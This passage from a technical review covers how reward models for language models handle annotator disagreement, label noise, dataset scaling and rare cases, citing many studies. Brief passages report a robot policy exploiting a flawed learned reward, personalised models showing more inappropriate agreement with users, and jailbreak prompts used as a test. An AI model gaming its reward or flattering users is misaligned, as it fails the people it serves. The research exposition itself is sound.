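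Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", which includes anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers. Most do not want to read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

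The loss to the minority can outweigh the benefit to everyone else. Suppose 80% of customers are well off, and reading about the grant has a value of −1 for each of them and 20 for each poorer customer. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but 80% of the labels count against mentioning the grant. A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them.

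Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, if every pair of responses appears equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. It does not always favour what the majority prefers. Suppose the dataset also contains four clumsy answers about ibuprofen:

- 80% of annotators rank the factual answer first, the cautious one second and the clumsy ones last.
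- 20% rank the cautious answer first, the clumsy ones next and the factual one last.

The factual answer wins 80% of its comparisons. The cautious answer wins 20% against the factual answer and 100% against the clumsy ones, for an average of 84%. The reward model therefore ranks the cautious answer higher, although 80% of people prefer the factual one. With only one clumsy answer in the dataset, the cautious answer's average would be 60% and the order would reverse. The ranking depends on which other responses the developers included.

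This also gives annotators a reason to lie. The 80% could make the factual answer rank first by pretending to like the cautious answer least.

Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the reward model still recovers the order of average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee recovering that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

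### How often people disagree, and what reward models do about it

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators chose opposite responses, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Differences in taste or unclear prompts contributed to over 75% of the disagreements they examined. Factual errors and other faults in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and some disagreements had several causes. If these samples are typical, treating all disagreement as error would considerably overstate the share of wrong labels.

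The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not reliably give nearly equal scores to two responses that divided annotators, though a reward model could in principle do so. The researchers used each model's score differences to tell these divisive pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when training included every annotator's label. Their score differences were about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

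One approach is to predict a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that outputs a mean and a variance. This raised the AUROC for identifying divisive pairs to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures are better than chance (0.5) but still too low to identify most divisive pairs reliably.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2023, called distributional preference learning, and tested it on the known conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the HH-RLHF dataset. Half of the labels are based on each criterion, but the reward model is trained without information about which one applied. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

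| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score uses the bottom 1% of a response's predicted range, so it penalises an answer that looks good by one criterion and terrible by the other. The improvement came from this rule, since using the distributional model's average score gave worse results than the standard model, but someone still has to decide when the harshest judgement should count most.

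Another reply is to learn a separate reward for each person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

reward for person i = λ₁ · base reward 1 + λ₂ · base reward 2 + …

The system learns the base rewards from many people's labels, then estimates a new user's weights from about 10 comparisons that it selects to be informative. In a test with real users, the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The method requires a record of who gave each label, which large anonymous datasets often lack.

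Neither method corrects a bias that everyone shares. If all annotators favour length by the same amount, the bias creates no differences between them for a distributional model to detect, and it becomes part of the base rewards. Personalisation could also treat a user's mistakes as preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a different form of personalisation, in which a matching user profile was placed directly before the question, and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

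### When more noisy data made robots behave worse

A trained policy's behaviour can get worse as the dataset grows, even if the share of wrong labels stays low and constant. Tien, He and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They recorded an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, labelled pairs of recordings using a known true reward, and trained a small neural network to learn a reward from the labels. They then trained new policies on the learned reward.

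The policies often failed even with perfect labels. The results below use 52,326 pairs:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The supervised results assume that test data resemble training data, but the policy reached situations the recordings did not cover.

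Tien and colleagues then added errors by drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 2.7% of labels wrong in a set of 7,140 pairs and 2.9% wrong in the set of 52,326. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, the larger set should have been worth about seven times as much as the smaller one, but the policy appeared to do worse with more data. In a related comparison on the feeding task, they tested a reward model trained on noisy labels against one trained on perfect labels. In the situations it had seen, the noisy-label model was closer to the true reward, but in those its policy reached, it was further away. Its measured accuracy therefore did not reveal the problem.

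This result may not transfer to language models, for several reasons. The larger set reused recordings heavily. It compared all pairs of 324 recordings, against 120 for the smaller set, so the number of independent recordings rose only 2.7-fold. The network was also trained from scratch on a short list of measurements such as joint angles, while a language reward model starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text. Finally, developers usually keep a language policy close to its starting point, which limits how far it can move into unfamiliar responses. However, Tien and colleagues tried a penalty of this general kind, and performance got worse.

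Later work on language models has found parts of the same pattern. In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested relied on superficial features more than people did. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues tried a length penalty that led to a fault fixed test sets could not reveal. Neither experiment added labels while keeping the flip rate constant, so neither tests whether a larger amount of equally noisy data would make a language model behave worse.

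## Do reward models keep improving as preference datasets grow?

Reward models usually get more accurate as their training data grows. On test pairs from the same source as the training pairs, each doubling of the data has added about one to five percentage points of accuracy. On pairs from other sources, more data can raise accuracy, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on what the test measures.

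### The first estimates

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, so the three doublings in that range added a little over 3 points. Doubling the model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

Mistakes in the held-out labels make these gains look smaller than they were. At the 17% flip rate implied by the labellers' agreement, a true gain of 1.7 points shows up as 1.1. The mistakes also limit measured accuracy to about 83%, so the straight line must eventually flatten.

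*Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward model accuracy had "not yet plateaued" as Meta collected more preference data. Shen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that accuracy keeps improving even with 2.9 million examples, but it supports a weaker claim. Meta measured this trend on the data it collected week by week, which made up only 1.4 million of the 2.9 million pairs. It also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different mixtures of the data, so neither model used all the pairs.

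The Llama 2 trend also mixes the effect of dataset size with that of coverage. For each new batch, annotators compared responses from the latest version of the chatbot, and Meta held out 1,000 pairs for testing. If Meta measured the trend on all of these test pairs, a reward model trained only on early batches was tested partly on responses from newer chatbots than those in its training data. Some of the improvement from adding later batches could then come from training on the newer responses rather than from having more labels.

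The gain per doubling also depends on how hard the test pairs are. Meta's final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Its average was 63.2%. If extra data raised accuracy by 4 points on clear pairs and not at all on the rest, and a quarter of the test pairs were clear, the average would rise by just 1 point. Meta argues that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chatbot, so a small average gain could still be useful.

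### More data from the same source

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets, ranging from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources.

On held-out pairs, accuracy rose most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the reward model. On the other datasets, reward models generally reached 95% of their final accuracy with the first 10 to 25% of the data. For a model that ended at 70% accuracy, the remaining 3.5 points took two to three and a half doublings, or 1 to 2 points per doubling, which is close to the figure for summaries. PKU-SafeRLHF probably gained more because its examples were less repetitive. Its small size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the Chatbot Arena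 dataset was similar in size.

Larger reward models gained less from each doubling of the preference data than smaller ones. One of the larger models, the chat version of Llama 2, had already trained on part of HH-RLHF, but the pattern also held for datasets released after that model. A large language model may already have learned much of what preference labels would teach it.

On RewardBench, adding data usually made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, presumably on safety, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 less relevant ones from HH-RLHF.

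Both sets of results make sense if extra pairs from one source mostly repeat the same kinds of prompts, responses and tastes. A reward model can score higher on held-out pairs from the same source by learning all of these, including any bias that the annotators share. A steady gain on those pairs each time the dataset doubles is therefore weak evidence that the model will be more accurate anywhere else.

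### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested how far the improvement continues. Paid annotation at the scale needed would be very expensive, so they inferred preferences from votes on public forums. For each question, they paired two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with more as preferred. If the asker had accepted an answer, that counted as one more upvote.

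The first comparison was between three forums, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from each. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% for Stack Exchange, 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole site, even on general chat, so a narrow range of topics did little harm here.

The main experiment used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model saw each pair once. During training, Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, which they sorted into three types:

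| Type of test | Which response should win | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | the one without a planted error or irrelevant content | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | the one that is correct or follows the instructions | no improvement on any set | loss falls slightly on two sets and rises on some harder ones | loss falls on all six |
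| Subjective (3 sets) | the one that people or GPT-4 preferred | no lasting fall | no lasting fall | no lasting fall |

Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. Going from 7.5 million to 15 million pairs therefore lowers the loss by about the same percentage as going from 75,000 to 150,000, but requires 100 times as many new pairs.

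The adversarial tests use bad responses that look good, such as a fluent answer to a different question. A reward model can improve on them just by giving less weight to length and formatting. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary preference dataset, HelpSteer2, scored 52% on the planted factual errors, and 78% once Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. But with this adjustment, loss still trended downward as the datasets grew, so the larger datasets seem to have improved more than the model's handling of style.

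On the objective tests, the effect of dataset size depended on model size. A reward model cannot prefer the correct answer to a graduate-level science question unless it has some way to identify it. The votes contain hints about correctness, but apparently only the 72-billion-parameter model could use them consistently.

The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. There was only one run of this size, so the drop could be a quirk of that run.

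### Why the subjective tests did not improve

The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, expert labels from HelpSteer2 and labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward models came to favour different styles from these judges. Early in training, the reward models relied on length even more than the Stack Exchange voters did. They relied on it less as the data and the models grew, and their accuracy rose on pairs where the shorter answer won. This change will lower their scores on a test whose labels favour long, heavily formatted responses.

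To check whether style affected the results, Wang and colleagues predicted the test labels from the reward model's scores together with each response's length and use of lists, headings and bold text. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. Style could therefore explain why larger models had seemed no better, but not why more data failed to help, because the loss still did not fall as the dataset grew. The adjustment also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where the trend was just as flat. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question.

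A rival explanation is that the test labels are too noisy to show progress. Wang and colleagues give examples of bad labels from Chatbot Arena, including a user's vote for a false proof about divisibility over a response that correctly disproved the claim. A few chosen examples don't establish how common such votes are, but random label errors would certainly hide some improvement. If a reward model's true accuracy rose by 5 points, its measured accuracy would rise by 3.4 points on a test with 16% of labels flipped, and by 2 points with 30% flipped. Either rise should still be visible on the full Chatbot Arena test, because its sample of about 16,000 votes keeps chance variation to around 0.4 points.

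Label noise could also raise the loss as a reward model grows more confident. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly but 20% of the test labels are wrong. Its average loss is 0.50 if the two scores in each pair differ by 1.4, and 0.65 if they differ by 3. But Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit the test labels when they compared results with and without the style adjustment, which removes this effect, and more data still did not lower the loss.

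The strongest evidence against the noise explanation comes from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting from either the plain language model or the one already trained on forum votes. The table shows how many Chatbot Arena votes each model matched, without adjustment for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Without forum votes | With forum votes | Gain |
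|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 62.2% | 65.5% | 3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 62.1% | 64.5% | 2.4 points |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 67.6% | 68.3% | 0.7 points |

Accuracy on the same votes ranged from 62.1% to 68.3%, so the labels are clean enough to tell a better reward model from a worse one. Training on forum votes also helped in every case, so it must have taught the models something relevant to what Chatbot Arena users like. However, adding more forum votes alone had not improved the test results.

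These results are consistent with a systematic difference in taste between Stack Exchange voters and the people and AI models that labelled the tests. With such a difference, more forum votes would make the reward model better at predicting the voters' preferences rather than the test labellers'. A few thousand pairs from a more suitable source could then correct how much weight the model gives each quality, while keeping what it had learned about recognising those qualities. Length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference, because adjusting for style changed the HelpSteer2 results very little.

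Two more tests suggest that the results depend on the judges' criteria. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and an AI judge then rated the choices. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best at 600,000 pairs. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

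The table also shows the same pattern that Shen and colleagues found. UltraFeedback had 14 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but without the forum votes, reward models trained on it were no more accurate. The benefit of adding the 15 million forum votes shrank to less than a point once developers had 800,000 ordinary preference pairs.

### What wrong labels cost in accuracy

The gain per doubling makes it possible to convert the doublings lost to random flips into lost accuracy. With a flip rate of η and a gain of g points per doubling,

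accuracy lost ≈ g · 2·log₂(1/(1 − 2η))

The table uses the rate for summaries and the lowest and highest rates for PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Flip rate | Doublings lost | At 1.1 points per doubling | At 2.4 points | At 4.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 21.8 |

Flipping 30% of the summary labels would reduce 64,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 10,000, so it should lower the reward model's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The equivalent of 10,000 comparisons is within the range that Stiennon and colleagues measured. The formula is less reliable outside that range. Its highest value is a loss of 21.8 points, but a reward model with 70% accuracy is only 20 points above chance.

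Existing mistakes in a dataset do not affect the calculation. If 16% of the labels were already wrong, 0.68 of the signal remained, and flipping another 30% at random leaves 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.27. Offsetting the extra flips still takes 2.6 doublings of the dataset.

Stiennon and colleagues did not flip any labels, so the closest test is by Shen and colleagues. With 30% of labels flipped, their median reward model lost 7% of its peak accuracy, or about 5 points if the peak was 70%. That is more than the 3 points predicted from summaries, but it would fit the formula if accuracy rose by 1.9 points with each doubling of the dataset, which is plausible for these datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gain per doubling is known, the formula predicts a loss of 6 to 12 points. The measured loss was 4 to 11 points, again assuming a 70% peak.

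The 2026 experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues suggests that replacing labels harms small datasets more. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, has only about 7,000 pairs. By the same rule, replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of its labels was equivalent to losing 0.8, 2 or 4 doublings of data, and accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3 to 5 points for each doubling lost. A dataset of that size is probably still on the steep early part of the learning curve.

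The formula gives another reason why reward models can seem unaffected by noise. If accuracy no longer depends on the amount of data, losing most of the data does not lower accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that RewardBench scores hardly changed with moderate label flipping, but the scores rarely improved with extra data either. This may be because most of the labels were redundant, not because wrong labels are harmless. Scores that still improve at 15 million pairs, such as those on the adversarial tests in *WorldPM*, should be more sensitive to noise, but Wang and colleagues did not test this by flipping labels.

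The formula also estimates how much perfect labels would help. Removing a random flip rate of 17% from the summary data would help as much as 1.2 doublings of the dataset, adding about 1.3 points of measured accuracy. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points. This comparison covers only random errors. Removing a bias that all the labellers shared might improve the reward model much more, but would probably lower its accuracy on held-out labels with the same bias.

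### Reward models that write their judgements

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write out a verdict such as "A is better" instead of producing a score. Some write a chain of reasoning first. Researchers have studied how these models scale with model size and training method more than with the number of preference pairs.

*CDRRM* (2026) is an exception. One part of its system writes a rubric for comparing two responses, and another part, the judge, applies the rubric and picks a winner. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples but showed no clear gain from there up to 20,000. The rubric writer's average score rose from 85.6 with 1,000 examples to 86.0 with 12,000, or about 0.1 points per doubling. *CDRRM* attributes the early plateau to the rubrics, which make the judge's task much simpler. A language model that can already evaluate an answer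 may need only a few examples to learn the format and the standard. By the formula above, a judge on such a plateau would also tolerate many random errors, but the experiment did not test that.

Larger generative models do not always judge much better. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a 235-billion-parameter generative judge chose correctly on 69.8% of pairs, just 3 points more than a 7-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter scoring model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family reached 70.0%. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), however, reports that the validation loss of its reward models falls as a power law in model size, given enough data.

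*RRC* (2026) reports that asking a generative model for several verdicts and taking the majority also raises accuracy, with diminishing returns. Like a majority vote among annotators, this averages out random errors but not an error that every verdict repeats.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 pairs of short stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the pairs. The training method made a large difference with the same kind of data. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. At one or two points per doubling of the dataset, no realistic increase in its size would produce a gain that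 large.

In a separate run, the same type of judge improved from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps. At 16 prompts per step, the run used at most 4,800 prompts, a small part of the available data. The judge was still improving quickly when the run ended, whereas performance in *CDRRM* plateaued early. But training time and the number of pairs seen rose together, so this run can't be used to estimate the gain from each doubling of data.

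Raychev and colleagues then used judges from different points in that run to train policies. The gold model rated the policy trained with the step-250 judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, above the one trained with the final judge, which had 82.3%. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate at every size, but they produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model also judged without reasoning, which may have favoured them, and a small check with a different AI judge was inconclusive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures the reward that optimisation achieves instead of relying on accuracy. Its datasets range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but even the largest contains only 1,000 different prompts.

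## How quickly do larger datasets cover rare cases?

A growing dataset picks up any particular rare case fairly soon after it becomes large enough to contain one example on average. But if there are very many kinds of rare case, some are always missing, and the share of future prompts that involve a missing case can shrink slowly. Wrong labels slow progress further, because a reward model needs several examples of a case before the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

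### The chance of missing a case

Suppose each pair has the same small probability p of being of a certain kind, independently of the others. A dataset of n pairs then contains np examples of that kind on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

| Pairs | Expected examples of a one-in-10,000 case | Chance of none | Chance of none for a one-in-a-million case |
|---|---|---|---|
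| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 37% |

If a case occurs with probability p in each independently sampled pair, a dataset needs about 3/p pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. A dataset ten times as large therefore has the same chance of including a case ten times as rare.

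The n in this formula is the number of independent draws, which can be far smaller than the number of pairs. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts gave up to 1.2 million pairs, but n is only 33,000 when the rare case is a kind of prompt, and it is the number of annotators when the rare case is a kind of annotator. If a group makes up 1% of users, 40 contractors drawn at random would include nobody from it 67% of the time, however many pairs they labelled. The 6,120 people behind the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues used would include about 61 members of the group.

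### Estimating what the dataset lacks

Developers rarely have a list of the rare cases they are missing. They can still estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind the dataset does not contain. The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, needs only a count of the kinds that appear exactly once:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

If a project sorts 100,000 prompts into kinds and finds 4,000 kinds with a single prompt each, about 4% of new prompts should be of a new kind. A prompt removed at random from the dataset has no match among the other 99,999 only if it was the sole example of its kind, which happens 4% of the time. The removed prompt can stand in for a new one, so the same percentage applies to new prompts.

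The estimate is right on average, but Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass under one is 1.4 times that under the other. This problem occurs when frequencies fall very quickly, for example when each kind is half as common as the one before.

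Good-Turing does work when frequencies follow a power law, meaning that each kind's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges almost as fast as any method could in this case. If the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the relative error with n prompts falls roughly as n^(−1/4), which is about 6% for 100,000 prompts, ignoring constants.

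For preference data, the estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the prompts. If every wording counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, while broad categories can hide a lack of prompts about, say, drug interactions. The estimate also gives trivial and dangerous gaps the same weight.

### Why error can fall as a power of the dataset size

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, connects missing mass to learning curves with a deliberately simple model. Each example is of kind i with probability θᵢ, and the learner memorises the label of every kind it has seen. It makes a mistake only when a new kind turns up, so its expected error equals the expected missing mass:

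error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n

If there are m equally common kinds, the error is (1 − 1/m)^n, which falls exponentially. But many real frequencies have a long tail. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^−(1+α), where a smaller α means that rare kinds make up more of the total. A rough derivation of the learning curve takes four steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has seen most kinds with a frequency above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones.
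2. Frequencies drop to 1/n at a rank of about n^(1/(1+α)).
3. All the kinds beyond rank k have a combined frequency of about k^(−α).
4. Putting the rank from step 2 in place of k gives an error of about n^(−α/(1+α)).

Hutter's more careful calculation gives the same exponent and a constant close to 1. The table applies his formula to three tails.

| α | Unseen share at 10,000 examples | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 | Growth needed to halve it |
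|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 8 times |
| 0.1 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 2,048 times |

With α = 1, growing a dataset from 10,000 examples to a million removes nine-tenths of its gaps. With α = 0.1, it removes a third of them, and no affordable amount of random sampling would remove the rest. Hutter found a tail close to α = 0 in the word frequencies of a book. More than half of the distinct words among the book's first 20,469 words appeared only once. The learning curve for classifying those words followed a power law reasonably well, then fell faster because a book contains a finite number of words.

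The table is not a reliable forecast for reward models. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning and does not know whether his link between the two exponents holds outside it. Its learner has no information about a kind of case it has not seen, whereas a neural network can generalize from similar kinds. Reward models seem to do this well, judging by how far training on mathematics questions carried over to general chat in *WorldPM*. The missing mass therefore overstates the error wherever old cases are a good guide to new ones, but this can't be assumed where old cases are misleading. For example, if nearly every drug question in the dataset concerned two drugs that are safe together, a reward model could wrongly treat a dangerous pair as safe.

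### What wrong labels add

Hutter also lets labels be wrong at random. This randomness puts a floor under the loss that no amount of data can remove. Above the floor, the loss is a power law with the same exponent as before, plus a term for the error in estimating each kind's label frequencies. That term falls as 1/n for squared loss and as 1/√n for absolute loss, so it does not change the overall rate for the long tails in the table.

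In his approximation for squared loss, a flip rate of η multiplies the loss above the floor by 1 + αη(1 − η). For α = 1, that loss rises by only 19% at a flip rate of 25% and 24% at 40%.

These increases are small partly because the loss measures error in the learner's estimate of the share of labels that favour a response. If the true share is 60% and the learner estimates 45%, the squared error is just 0.02, but the learner ranks the wrong response first. Suppose instead that the learner ranks responses by majority vote within each kind and chooses at random for unseen kinds and ties. For α = 1 and a large dataset, flipping 25% of labels then nearly doubles the number of ranking errors, and flipping 40% multiplies it by about 4.5. Compensating would take about 3.5 times as much data at 25% and 20 times as much at 40%, close to the 4 and 25 times given by the (1 − 2η)² rule.

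Random flips do not change the exponent under this measure either, so they delay coverage of the long tail by a constant factor. They add proportionally fewer ranking errors when the tail is very heavy. For α = 0.1, the same flip rates raise the number of errors by only about 10% and 30%, because most errors come from kinds of case that nobody has labelled.

### How many pairs one rare case needs

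For a single rare case, flip rate and rarity multiply. Suppose a reward model treats all pairs of one kind as votes on the same question and goes with the majority. To be right with 95% probability, it needs roughly

labels ≈ 2.7 × 4η(1 − η) / (1 − 2η)²

and a random sample must contain that number divided by p. The table gives exact counts for odd numbers of votes and a case with a frequency of one in 10,000.

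| Flip rate | Labels needed for a 95% reliable majority | Pairs needed in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3 | 30,000 |
| 16% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 25% | 9 | 90,000 |
| 40% | about 65 | about 650,000 |

For a one-in-a-million case, the values in the last column would be 100 times larger, so the dataset would need 9 million pairs at a 25% flip rate and 65 million at 40%.

These datasets contain the required number of examples on average, but a sample of 90,000 pairs has only a 54% chance of containing nine or more. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 144,000 pairs.

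The number of pairs a project needs to cover a rare case depends on the flip rate for that case. A project that used its average flip rate of 16% would plan for 50,000 pairs, but if the rate on drug questions is 40%, it would need 13 times as many. If most annotators make the same mistake, collecting more labels reinforces the mistake instead of correcting it.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not show any of this, because a case that occurs once in 10,000 prompts can change average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. That is about a fortieth of the chance variation on the Chatbot Arena test, which would contain one or two examples of the case. Finding 100 test examples by random sampling would take about a million pairs. But a thousand different kinds of cases, each this rare, would together make up 10% of all prompts.

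### Learning from a single example

Some kinds of case appear only once in a dataset. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that an accurate learner has to memorise these single examples, including some with wrong labels.

He counts a label as memorised if a model trained with the example reproduces it and a model trained without the example usually would not:

memorisation = P(correct recall, trained with the example) − P(correct recall, trained without it)

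Suppose a dataset of n examples contains only one prompt of an unusual kind. That kind might have a frequency of around 1/n, so that learning it would help with future prompts, or it might be so rare that it will practically never return. One example isn't enough to tell which. Memorising the example does little harm if the kind is that rare, but ignoring it loses accuracy each time the kind returns, so the best policy is to memorise it.

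Feldman proves that when an example is the only one of its kind in the dataset, failing to fit it raises the learner's error by at least τ, the expected frequency of a kind given that it appeared once. For n = 50,000 examples spread over 50,000 kinds with frequencies proportional to 1/i, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With two possible labels, as in preference data, the best achievable error is 8.5%. This matches the Good-Turing estimate that 17% of future cases will be of unseen kinds, since guessing gets half of those wrong. A learner that also guesses on the kinds seen once has an error 4 percentage points higher, an increase of almost half.

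The proof depends on some kinds of examples having frequencies near 1/n. If all the rare kinds were much rarer than that, ignoring the only example of a kind would barely increase the error.

### Why one wrong label costs more in the tail

One more wrong label hardly changes the majority for a kind of case that has a hundred labels. But if a kind's only label is wrong, a learner that memorises it will misjudge every future case of that kind. In Feldman's example, each such wrong label causes about one error in every 106,000 future cases.

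His extension to noisy labels shows what memorising is still worth. The cost of not fitting a single example is multiplied by the margin by which its label is more likely to be right than wrong. With two labels and no other information about the case, that margin is 1 − 2η. Kinds seen once make up about 8% of future cases in the example, so the effect on error is as follows:

| Flip rate on single examples | Error from guessing | Error from memorising | Saving |
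|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 points | 0 | 4 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |

Memorising remains the better choice at any flip rate below 50%, but the learner cannot tell which memorised labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled samples as statistically indistinguishable, during training, from useful examples of rare groups. *When Data is the Algorithm* proposes using a reward model's scores to filter out noisy pairs. On a rare kind of prompt, though, the scores could just as well contradict the label because the reward model never learned the case, and the filter would then delete the only example.

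Regularisation can stop a reward model from memorising flipped labels, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from a single correct label. Feldman gives the example of differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. It reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers and from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. Research he cites found that the examples misclassified as a result were mostly outliers or otherwise unusual.

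In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that the memorised images in standard datasets were a mixture of mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing these images from training significantly lowered accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites research on images and language as support, but warns that memorised errors may hurt performance when noise is high and that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine memorised rare features to handle combinations they never saw.

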